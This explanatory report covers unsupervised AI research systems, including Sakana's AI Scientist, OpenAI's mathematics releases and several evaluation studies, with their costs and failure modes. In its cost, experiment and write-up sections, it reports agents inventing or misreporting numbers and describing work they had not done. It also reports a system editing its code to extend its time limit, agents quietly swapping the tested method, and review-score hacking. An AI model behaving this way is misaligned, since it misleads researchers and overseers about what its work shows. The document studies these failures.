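# Risks of cheap, unsupervised AI systems that do original research

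## What it means for an AI system to do research without supervision

An unsupervised research system is an AI system that takes a project from question to written result without a person judging the steps in between. The result may be a machine-learning paper, a mathematical proof or a report on a laboratory experiment. Such systems grew out of assisted research, in which AI does parts of the work while a person chooses the question, judges the steps and is responsible for the result. AI is now routinely used in science. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counted about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, about 26 percent more than in 2024. The report described autonomous systems as being at an early stage, but results in mathematics over the following months have made that assessment partly out of date.

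Most current systems run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore answer questions, write computer code and draft prose. An agent is an AI model that acts in a loop: it runs code, uses tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. Researchers often release a paper as a preprint before peer review, in which other specialists judge it before publication. In the experimental sciences, a further test is replication, which means repeating a study to see whether the result appears again. Mathematicians can instead use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. AI laboratories mostly use one called Lean.

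### Work, supervision and price

Descriptions of "AI scientists" often fail to distinguish how much of the work the AI does, whether a person judges the steps, and what a result costs, though these can vary independently. At the start of August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released ten results on long-standing open problems, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model generated the mathematical arguments. The tokens needed to find them (the units of text by which companies bill for language models) would have cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 a problem. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the same model's help, and OpenAI took responsibility for their correctness. Taking responsibility for a result is different from supervising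 the research, however, and the model had already done nearly all of the mathematics when people began preparing these manuscripts.

Expensive AI research is not necessarily supervised either. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had worked on the problem, allege that the company accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent some $15 million of computing power on the solution. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies the allegations. If the sum is about right, that one solution cost as much as a million papers at $15 each, the price that *AI researchers are coming* (Sachs, 2026) gives for the automatic research system of the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI.

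An AI system's autonomy is separate from the quality of its research. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, grades autonomy from 0, where AI is an ordinary computational tool, to 5, where a system finds important problems and pursues them without human involvement in the discovery. The grade does not measure capability, reliability or scientific significance. The results of a level 5 system can be wrong or unimportant, and a level 3 system, which runs experiments within a space that people have defined, can still discover something that matters.

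### From assistant to unsupervised system

A shorter scale is enough to describe supervision. It runs from the assistant, through the directed agent, to the unsupervised system.

An AI assistant does a bounded task, such as searching the literature or writing a piece of code, and gives the result to the person who asked for it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5, one of the company's language models, had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that already existed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. This was useful as a literature search, but people misread the results and publicly claimed that the solutions were new.

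A directed agent carries out many steps by itself but follows a person's plan. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes a level like this, where people supply the hypothesis, the agent completes a fixed stage of the work, and control then returns to the scientist. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) presents a working example, a workbench that runs on Google's Gemini models. A coordinating agent assigns tasks to several parallel lines of work, and the mathematician redirects them while the research is under way.

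AI research systems vary in how often they return control to a person. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes a "research associate" mode in which the researcher writes a plan and a set of rules, such as changing only one variable per experiment. The agent then works for hours or days without waiting for input between experiments. A researcher who reads only the final report of such a run provides almost no supervision. The guide warns that an agent may pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially when the plan lacks detail.

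An unsupervised system receives a question and returns a finished result. For example, a team asked Aletheia, an agent for mathematical research, to calculate the eigenweights (constants from arithmetic geometry) for all the classical groups (standard families of symmetries). According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia did everything from understanding the problem to the final calculation on its own.

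People are still involved at the start and end of unsupervised research. Somebody gave Aletheia its task. In a twelve-week study of 936 agents, described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, people selected broad themes and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses of 936 studies. Sakana's researchers filtered their system's finished papers before submitting three of them to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. They checked that a paper fitted the theme, that its code ran correctly and that its format was right, but they did not intervene in the scientific workflow, according to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*. A filter like this catches a broken program, but it does much less to establish that an experiment tested what the paper claims, because that depends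 on a long series of choices nobody watched.

Surveys can therefore grade the same software very differently. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) rates Sakana's system L4, the top level of a five-level scale, which is for systems whose results determine their own next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), whose scale also runs from L0 to L4, rates it L2 because people still have the authority to verify and accept a result. The first grade is based on what the software does and the second on who has final authority over its results, but neither shows whether anyone checked the intermediate steps.

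### History

Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. In the 1960s and 1970s, the DENDRAL project at Stanford inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements, using rules its builders had taken from experts. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician (AM), from 1977, was more open-ended. It generated and modified short computer programs, each representing a mathematical concept. For example, a program that tested whether two lists had the same length represented the equality of two numbers. AM chose which programs to extend next using rules of thumb drawn from the practice of mathematicians.

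Lenat claimed that AM had rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above two is the sum of two primes) and the fundamental theorem of arithmetic (every whole number above one breaks down into primes in exactly one way). Critics replied that he had read too much into the output. Lenat later conceded that any system that produces enough short programs of this kind will produce some that an observer can interpret as sophisticated mathematics. AM also had a rule that raised the priority of any concept the user had recently mentioned, so a user could steer the search without this showing much in the results. The field still struggles with eager readers who mistake output for discoveries and with human help that nobody counts.

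The robot scientist Adam added physical experiments. Adam worked on the genetics of baker's yeast, and a team that included King described it in papers published in 2004 and 2009. It represented background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements, selected experiments that would discriminate among the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King, describing his own project, calls Adam the first machine to make novel scientific discoveries in this way, but adds that it could work only in a narrow and highly structured domain. A recent yeast system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden combines the same approach with a language model. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, the system generated 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids,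 but the researchers chose which five amino acids to test, and people still did some of the physical work.

Sakana's system, The AI Scientist, appeared in 2024. It does machine-learning research, where experiments are computer programs, so an agent that can write and run code can do them without a laboratory or human help. An independent team that tested the 2024 version found incomplete sections, outdated references and incorrect or invented numbers, according to Sachs. A later version produced one paper that passed review for a conference workshop in 2025. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that at least three companies and research laboratories publicised their first "AI-generated" results in that year alone.

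Mathematics then moved faster than most mathematicians had expected. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions, as described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In April, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) still reported no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in domains where discovery amounts to searching a predetermined space. In May, OpenAI released a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in geometry. The ten results followed in August and the Navier–Stokes announcement in September, and on 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts at once. Anthropic and Google have also reported advances, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026).

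Some of these claims are much better supported than others. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. One was a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. The company at first withheld the text, which is now public, and a critic in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* flatly rejects the claim that it solves half of the corresponding prize problem. In November, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to obtain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reports that researchers have verified the proof, but it is a Russian-language summary of press reports, so this claim should be treated with caution until a more direct account supports it.

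### New risks or larger ones

The central question about cheap, unsupervised AI systems is whether removing the supervisor and lowering the price create new risks or only enlarge those that AI-assisted research already has. Larger existing risks call for more of the current safeguards, such as reviewers and replications, but new risks may need safeguards that nobody has built.

A lower price increases the number of results, while removing the supervisor reduces what anyone knows about each one, including which attempts failed, why the agent dropped one analysis and kept another, and whether it rechecked a surprising number. Some of this information may be in the system's logs, but someone would need the time to read them.

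Some faults in AI results, though, have causes other than missing supervision. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a project in which Krenn and two physicists used AI algorithms to design gravitational-wave detectors. The program found more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than existing ones. The researchers had followed the work closely and could confirm the designs by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still did not understand why the designs worked.

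A fair test would compare the same AI with and without a supervisor, but such comparisons are hard to find. The study of 936 agents compared the agents' papers with recent human preprints in a blind test. Times Higher Education reports that the agents' papers scored higher on experimental rigour and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. This comparison doesn't show what a supervisor would have added to the agents' papers.

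The candidate risks are these:

- False results: a system may return claims that are wrong, and OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts for errors within a day of release, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported.
- Unreadable results: a proof may be correct and still beyond the specialists who want to use it, and the number theorist Dongryul Kim, whom 72news.ru quotes, doubts that anyone yet understands OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture.
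- Misattributed results: a system may return known work, or another person's idea, as though it were new.
- Dangerous results: a finding may do harm because it is correct, and Krenn and Champion give as examples an easily reproducible bioweapon and an algorithm that breaks modern encryption.
- Misconduct by agents: an agent may invent data, tamper with the test that scores its work, or act outside the limits that its operators set.

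## How an unsupervised system produces a paper, and what it costs

Sakana's AI Scientist is among the best-documented unsupervised research systems, because its builders published the code and a long account of its failures, and outsiders have tested it. The first version, from 2024, extends a template, a short working program that a person supplies, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The second, from 2025, needs only a broad theme and writes its own code from scratch. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions. In both, an ordinary program calls existing language models in a set order, passes the output of each step to the next and decides when each step is finished.

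### Ideas and the search for earlier work

The 2024 version starts from the template, a description of the task and one or two sample ideas. The system prompts a language model to act as an ambitious PhD student and propose an idea that differs from those already on its list. The model returns a structured record containing a title, an experimental plan and its own scores, from 1 to 10, for the idea's interest, feasibility and novelty. The second version produces something closer to an abstract for a proposed paper. Yamada and colleagues found that separate runs often produced very similar ideas, and that the creative ones were often too difficult for the system to implement.

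The first step also needs more human preparation than "autonomous" suggests. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave the 2024 version a topic of their own, recommendation algorithms that use less energy. They had to write a template in a special format, which took about 15 hours, and supply two sample ideas, though they had expected just to type in a prompt. The marks for interest and feasibility had no visible effect on what the system did next.

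The system then checks whether an idea is new. It sends a query to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and a language model reads the titles and abstracts of the top ten results. The model can refine the query up to ten times before it labels the idea novel or not, and the system drops ideas that overlap too much with existing work. In Beel and colleagues' test, all 12 ideas passed, including the two samples, which the researchers knew were not entirely new. One of the ten generated ideas was micro-batching, an established technique for processing training data in small portions. One of the samples was e-fold cross-validation, an energy-saving way to test a model, and Semantic Scholar already listed papers under that name. The system's later search for references also missed those papers, so its finished paper on e-fold cross-validation did not cite them.

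Beel and colleagues think that the literature search matches keywords without synthesizing what it finds. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that their system can write a whole paper on an idea without noticing that someone has already explored it. They also report one case in which the system proposed an idea that a human team later pursued independently, carried out better and published in a physics journal.

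### Experiments

The next step turns an idea into code. In the 2024 version, a coding assistant called Aider edits the template to run up to five experiments. If a program crashes, Aider receives the error message and has up to four attempts to fix the code. Each experiment has a two-hour limit, though in some runs the system edited the code to extend it. The results, plots and notes go into a log that the later steps use.

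Five of the 12 experiments in Beel and colleagues' test failed because of coding errors, often after the system had cycled through faulty versions of the same program. The system made only small changes to its template. The first round of editing added an average of 529 characters to the original 6,260, or about 8 percent, and the fifth round added an average of 21.

An experiment that crashes does little harm, since it leaves nothing to publish, but the one on e-fold cross-validation did not crash. The system planned to test four values of a setting but used 2 throughout, and it never re-ran the standard method for comparison. In the output, e-fold cross-validation performed better than the standard method. Beel and colleagues call this impossible, because the technique can save energy but by design cannot improve performance.

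An agent can end up testing something other than the original idea, as Trehan and Chopra (2026) observed in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They built a pipeline of six language-model agents with only basic tools, added a commercial coding agent, and tried to take four machine-learning ideas from hypothesis to finished paper. Three attempts failed. In one of them, the agent had to combine two published methods for planning in simulated environments. It ran into time limits after 1 percent of the training steps, treated the slowness as an error, and rewrote the program around a simpler, more familiar method. The new program was faster but no longer tested the proposed combination. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift and list it as a main cause of all three failures. They also saw agents keep testing a hypothesis when the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, was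 performing 95 percent below its established level, which made any comparison with it meaningless.

The second version of the AI Scientist replaces the fixed sequence of experiments with a search over many variants. Each variant is a node in a tree and consists of a script with its plan, results, plots and any error message. A language model writes the script, the system runs it for at most an hour, and a second model, which can interpret images, inspects the plots. The system marks the node as buggy if the script crashes or a plot is misleading. It then chooses several nodes to extend in parallel, trying to repair buggy ones and refine those with the most promising results.

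The search has four stages. The system first gets a prototype to work, then tunes its settings, then runs the main experiments, and finally removes or changes components to see what each contributes (an ablation study). After each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from it. For the papers that Sakana submitted to a workshop, the stages were limited to 21, 12, 12 and 12 nodes, respectively.

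Sakana's automated reviewer scored papers from larger searches higher, but a search that keeps the best of many variants also tends to keep lucky results and errors that make results look good. The system can repeat an experiment with different random starting values and report the average and spread, which helps against luck but not against an error that every repetition shares. Yamada and colleagues say one such error was common in the 2024 version's work on language models. The code gave a model part of the text it had to predict, so its predictions looked much better than they were.

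Jr. AI Scientist, a University of Tokyo system that extends Sakana's second version, has an even stronger form of selection. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) start it from one published paper and its code. One stage of its experiments allows 50 attempts and ends when a working version beats the original method. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of beating the original by luck, 50 attempts would produce at least one lucky win about 92 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and luck is a poor explanation for a large improvement. But readers can't judge how much luck was involved unless the paper also reports the attempts that lost.

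### Write-up and automated review

The write-up step turns the log and plots into a formatted conference paper. In the 2024 version, Aider fills in a blank document section by section, searches for references in up to 20 rounds, and has five attempts to correct formatting errors. In the second version, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers) drafts the text, and an image-reading model checks that each figure matches its caption.

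Beel and colleagues received seven manuscripts from their seven completed experiments. Four contained incorrect or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated sections or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median paper had five references, and only five of the 34 references across all seven papers were from 2020 or later. Yamada and colleagues found similar faults in a paper they otherwise considered good. It named the wrong graphics processors, which the system had no way to identify, and described a result that got 3.3 percent worse as an improvement.

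These faults arise partly from how a pipeline passes information between steps. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents often evaluated an experiment from an earlier step's summary instead of the raw output, and they traced some of the agents' unjustified claims of success to this. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, add that a pipeline can finish a paper even when its evidence is weak or corrupted, because nothing forces the writing step to drop a claim that an earlier step has put in doubt. In one run of their system, the draft earned a strong score for its writing although the project contained duplicate result files and lacked a necessary control experiment. They base this analysis on their system's records and a reading of earlier designs, and they do not claim that their remedy outperforms other systems.

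The last step is an automated review. A language model writes five separate reviews following the guidelines of a leading machine-learning conference and combines them into scores and a decision to accept or reject the paper. The model is given the finished paper but not the code or the logs. In Beel and colleagues' test, it rejected all seven manuscripts but missed their most serious errors.

Builders also use automated reviewers to compare their systems. On a reviewing program called DeepReviewer, papers from Jr. AI Scientist averaged 5.75, against 3.30 for Sakana's first version and 2.75 for its second. Sakana's second version scored lower than its first, although it is the one that produced a paper good enough for human reviewers. Miyai and colleagues list "review-score hacking", in which a system raises its score without doing better research, among the risks they met while developing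 Jr. AI Scientist. The others include poor citation, misinterpreted results and descriptions of work that the system had not done, which they found hard to detect.

### The peer-review test

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from the second version to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", covered the limitations of deep learning and ideas that had not worked. The conference leadership and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the test. They told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

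One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45 percent of submissions. The other two did not reach the threshold. The team withdrew all three, as it had decided to do whatever the outcome, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted the one that met the threshold.

That paper reported that a change to the training of a neural network did not help it solve unfamiliar arithmetic expressions. Yamada and colleagues later examined the code and found that about 57 percent of the test examples also appeared in the training data, so the test was a poor measure of how the network handled unfamiliar expressions. The reviewers had asked for a clearer rationale, other types of network and a wider range of tasks. They did not list the overlap as a weakness, and they had little chance of noticing it from the paper alone.

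Passing this review was also not very difficult. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference. At the workshop's rate, three typical submissions would have led to about two acceptances, while the AI Scientist would have had one from its three. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* quotes Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, as saying that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. Sakana's team judged in its own review that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

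Sakana's researchers had also filtered heavily before submitting anything. The system generated 161 ideas. The team selected some of them, ran 30 experimental attempts, and picked three of the 37 resulting drafts. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this selection, along with many worse ones. This is a fair defence of the claim that an AI system wrote them, but it doesn't show how a typical draft would have fared, and reviewers of unfiltered output would mostly see typical drafts.

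Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author, accepted the paper from Trehan and Chopra's one successful attempt. The paper was about the limits of a method for detecting attempts to bypass a language model's safety rules. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers gave the paper scores of 4, 6 and 4, and a human reviewer gave it 4, a borderline acceptance. Trehan and Chopra estimated that AI did at least 95 percent of the experimental design, execution and writing. But people shortlisted the ideas, asked the source papers' authors about them, and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft. A person also had to point out that some of the experiment's output was degenerate, which the evaluating agent had missed.

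All these tests used language models from 2024 and 2025, so current systems probably fail less often. Yamada and colleagues found that papers received better automated reviews when the system ran on newer models. But some faults may disappear more slowly than others. A better coding agent can use the error message from a crash to repair it, but it gets no such message when an experiment runs smoothly and tests the wrong thing.

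### Mathematics from a single prompt

OpenAI describes a much simpler procedure for its recent mathematics. It says nearly every paper in its October 2026 release came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. By that account, no separate program divides the work into ideas, experiments and write-up, and the model decides what to try and when to stop.

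Mathematics is well suited to this procedure because a proof can contain everything a reader needs to check it, and a correct proof remains correct however many failed attempts came before it. A machine-learning result depends on code, data and choices that the paper only summarises, as the overlap in the workshop paper shows. A missing record of the process is therefore a bigger problem for the AI Scientist's papers than for a proof, at least for judging whether the result is true.

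The record still matters for judging how autonomous the system was and what its results cost. OpenAI did not release the prompts for the October papers. A prompt might contain only a problem statement, or it might include several pages of advice on how to solve the problem. The agent that succeeded might also have been one of many given the same prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

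For the August release of ten results, the model had also translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI published an account, written by a model, of how each proof came about. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that this account was reconstructed from reasoning records that OpenAI had not published.

### What a result costs

Builders and testers calculate their published costs differently. Some figures cover a whole batch of attempts, others cover only the attempts that succeeded, and most leave out the cost of human work.

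| Source of the figure | Stated cost | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and colleagues, 2024 version | About $10–15 a paper | A run on about 50 ideas, divided among the finished papers | Writing the template and checking the papers |
| Beel and colleagues, 2024 version | $6 a paper | Fees for the language model | Electricity, set-up and about 3.5 hours of human work a paper |
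| Scientific American, second version | About $140 a paper | An estimate by Jeff Clune, one of the builders, for a passable paper produced within 15 hours | Human selection among drafts |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $2,000 for ten results | Tokens needed to find the ten solutions | Problems the model failed to solve, and work on the manuscripts |
| Engadget, October 2026 | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro use per average result | Computing time, with no price in dollars | Compute for each individual problem |

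Willison's post gives the August figure as almost $2,000 per problem, which is ten times too high. OpenAI calculated the actual figure by pricing the unreleased model's tokens at the rates it charges for another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may differ from what the unreleased model cost to run.

The cost of an AI Scientist paper depends heavily on which language model the system uses. The 2024 version was run on three templates with each of four models. The three runs with Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost about $750 together and produced 81 papers, or roughly $9 each. The runs with DeepSeek Coder, a model whose weights anyone can download, cost about $30 and produced 79 papers, or less than 40 cents each. The automated reviewer scored the Claude papers only slightly higher, with averages between 2.9 and 3.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 for the DeepSeek papers. Both ranges are below the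 borderline for acceptance.

These sums appear to exclude the hardware for the experiments. Each run used eight Nvidia H100 processors for about 12 hours, or 96 processor-hours. The runs with DeepSeek Coder cost about $10 each, which would cover that time only at about ten cents per processor-hour, far below the usual rental price. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, the hardware would add $192 to each run and raise the cost of a DeepSeek Coder paper from 40 cents to about $8.

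Leaving out failed attempts causes a larger distortion. If an attempt costs *c* on average and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. For example, if an attempt costs $5 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $50. Reporting only the $5 spent on the successful attempt understates the cost by a factor of ten.

Beel and colleagues' test can serve as a worked example, because they reported every attempt and the total bill of $42:

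- Twelve ideas entered the experiments, at $3.50 each.
- Seven became manuscripts, at $6 each.
- Three of those manuscripts had no incorrect or invented numbers, at $14 each.
- None was likely to be accepted at a reputable conference or journal, in the testers' judgement, so the price of a publishable paper has no finite value here.

The test also took about 25 hours of human work, not counting installation, and an undergraduate did most of it. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that work would cost $500, almost 12 times the fees for the language model. It comes to more than eight hours for each of the three manuscripts without numerical errors. Beel and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would need 10 to 20 hours to write a paper of similar quality unaided, so the saving is real but much smaller than one would expect from the $6 price.

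The same correction applies to OpenAI's $200 a problem. The company called the ten results a selection and, as Willison pointed out, gave no information about unsuccessful attempts. If the model had attempted 100 problems at the same average cost and solved only these ten, each solution would have cost $2,000. The real success rate might be much higher or lower. Failures may also cost more than successes, because a run that finds no proof may continue until its budget runs out. The October release did give information about the number of problems attempted, according to Engadget, but without knowing the compute spent on each problem, nobody outside the company can work out how much the failures added.

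Even $2,000 would be very little to pay for solving a problem that had been open for a decade. The correction matters more for deciding which price applies to which risk. Anyone who needs a correct result has to pay for the failed attempts and for finding out which ones failed. A person who only wants another publication, correct or not, can pay just the uncorrected price, which for Sakana's 2024 system was between 40 cents and about $20 in fees, depending on the model.

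## What a supervising researcher adds

A supervising researcher chooses a question worth asking, notices when a result looks too good to be true, and knows things about the field that nobody has written down. The supervisor can also stop work that becomes dangerous, and is accountable for the result once it is public. A second AI system could do some of this. Human supervisors may also do it badly, so the loss from removing one depends on how much that person was contributing.

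### Experiments with and without human input

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested one research system under seven schedules of human input. The system takes an idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. Each schedule covered the same ten machine-learning topics, and each paper received a quality score from 1 to 10, with 5 or more counting as acceptance. The study's acceptance rates include only valid papers, whereas the last column below counts acceptances out of all ten topics.

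| Schedule | Where the system received human input | Valid papers | Mean score | Accepted, out of ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypothesis, design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, design, final check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | All six stages of Pre- and Post-Experiment | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
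| Thorough | The boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

A researcher's input before the experiments made the plans feasible. In one project, it cut a design from 240 combinations of settings to 60. Input after the experiments kept the paper's claims within what the results supported, but it could not replace missing evidence. Step-by-Step involved far more human input than CoPilot but did worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many approvals without comment, which gave the system no new information.

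However, the human input came from a script, not a live person. The experiment therefore measures how much good advice helps at particular stages, but not whether a busy supervisor would have thought of it. Each schedule also had only one run per topic. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the fully automatic version three times per topic and kept the best result, which raised its mean score to 5.62, above every schedule except CoPilot. Only three of those ten papers reached the acceptance score, though, so cheap repeated runs provided only part of the benefit of the advice.

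Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, made a similar comparison in social science. In one version of their system, a language model handled every stage of a statistical study. In the other, fixed programs prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Each version completed 100 runs on four health and population datasets, at about a dollar a run. Three experts found critical failures in 72 percent of the unsupervised runs and 16 percent of the others.

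That gap makes supervision look better at producing good studies than it was, because a run counted as successfully containing a flaw if the supervisor refused to approve publication over it. The supervisor's main contribution was often to stop a bad paper from being published. By a narrower measure, the study's design could not support its causal claim in 35 percent of supervised runs, compared with 69 percent of unsupervised ones.

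The two versions also differed in their software. In a smaller test with 20 runs per condition, removing the human approvals raised the number of failures from 4 to 7 with the fixed programs in place and from 9 to 14 without them. Both differences favour human approval, but neither is large enough to rule out chance. Removing the fixed programs had a somewhat larger effect, which suggests that some of the benefit credited to supervision may come from using fixed programs for the statistics instead of letting a language model improvise them.

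In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents harder and less well-defined questions, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The central question of one paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and that of the other was about how to detect when a model receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

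They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and the authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half of their model budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures.

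Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the team have argued publicly that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. No agent worked with a supervisor, so the study cannot measure what a supervisor would have added. But the failures occurred at points where a supervisor would normally step in, such as when a student gives up on a promising idea after one weak test.

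According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure covers six months of work by the company's own researchers, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. Researchers may have stepped in to rescue a task or only to state a preference, so the figure does not show that half of these tasks would have failed without help. Each task is also only part of a research project, and much more can go wrong in a whole project.

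### Choosing the question

Most systems that run without supervision still get their question from a person. A system that chooses its own question may pick one that its data cannot answer. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, choosing such a question was the main fault in 17 of the 100 unsupervised runs and 4 of the 100 supervised ones. Some of these questions depended on variables that the dataset did not contain.

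A second AI system can catch many errors of this kind. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built a team of agents that criticise each other's proposals before any experiment runs. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team placed on average at the 74th percentile of the public leaderboards, compared with the 66th for a single-agent system with the same computing budget. However, the agents had an easier job than a research supervisor. People had already set each task and its measure of success, so the agents could assume the score was worth raising and only had to judge whether a proposal would raise it.

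People still make most of those judgements. OpenAI reports that high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of its agents' output and that people set the research priorities. This may change, since the company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. A system that chooses badly may produce a correct paper that nobody needed. One such paper does little harm, but if there are thousands, somebody has to sort through them.

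### Noticing a suspicious result

In one of Liu and colleagues' projects, the fully automatic version of the system produced a paper despite an obvious warning sign. The topic was cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly testing it on data held back from training. The system compared eight cross-validation methods and found zero error and zero variation for all of them. A checking program flagged the identical results, but the run continued. Another program confirmed that the numbers in the paper matched the experiment's records, because the experiment had recorded zeros. In the CoPilot version, the system received scripted advice to check that the methods gave different outcomes, and the resulting paper had a usable comparison.

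Software could have prevented this failure by halting the run at the first warning. Other automatic checks already work well. Gao and colleagues' system repeats an experiment with a new random starting value when an improvement is small enough to be luck. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught all five.

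A result that is plausible on paper but impossible in context is harder to recognise. Beel and colleagues could reject their system's finding on e-fold cross-validation because they knew what the technique could and could not do. An AI reviewer might know this too, but its objection helps only if it changes what the system does next. Kirgis and colleagues' agents sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. The reviews mixed serious objections with many minor ones, and no one with better judgement picked out the serious ones.

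AI reviewers may also have their own biases. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that they preferred AI-written papers to human-written ones, whichever language model did the reviewing, and consistently undervalued some work that human experts had rated higher. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to write complete reviews and concluded that fully automated reviewing would make peer review less accurate. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, while the other tools were much harsher and the agents' own review program never recommended acceptance. But both papers in that study were bad, so rejecting them doesn't show that a reviewer can tell good work from bad.

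### Knowing what nobody has written down

Published papers leave out many of the choices behind a result. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) gives the examples of how researchers treated missing values, which cases they excluded and how they transformed their variables. Other researchers often fail to reproduce a result because they cannot tell what the original team chose. An experienced supervisor knows what is customary in the field, which datasets have defects, and which attractive ideas several groups have tried and dropped without publishing.

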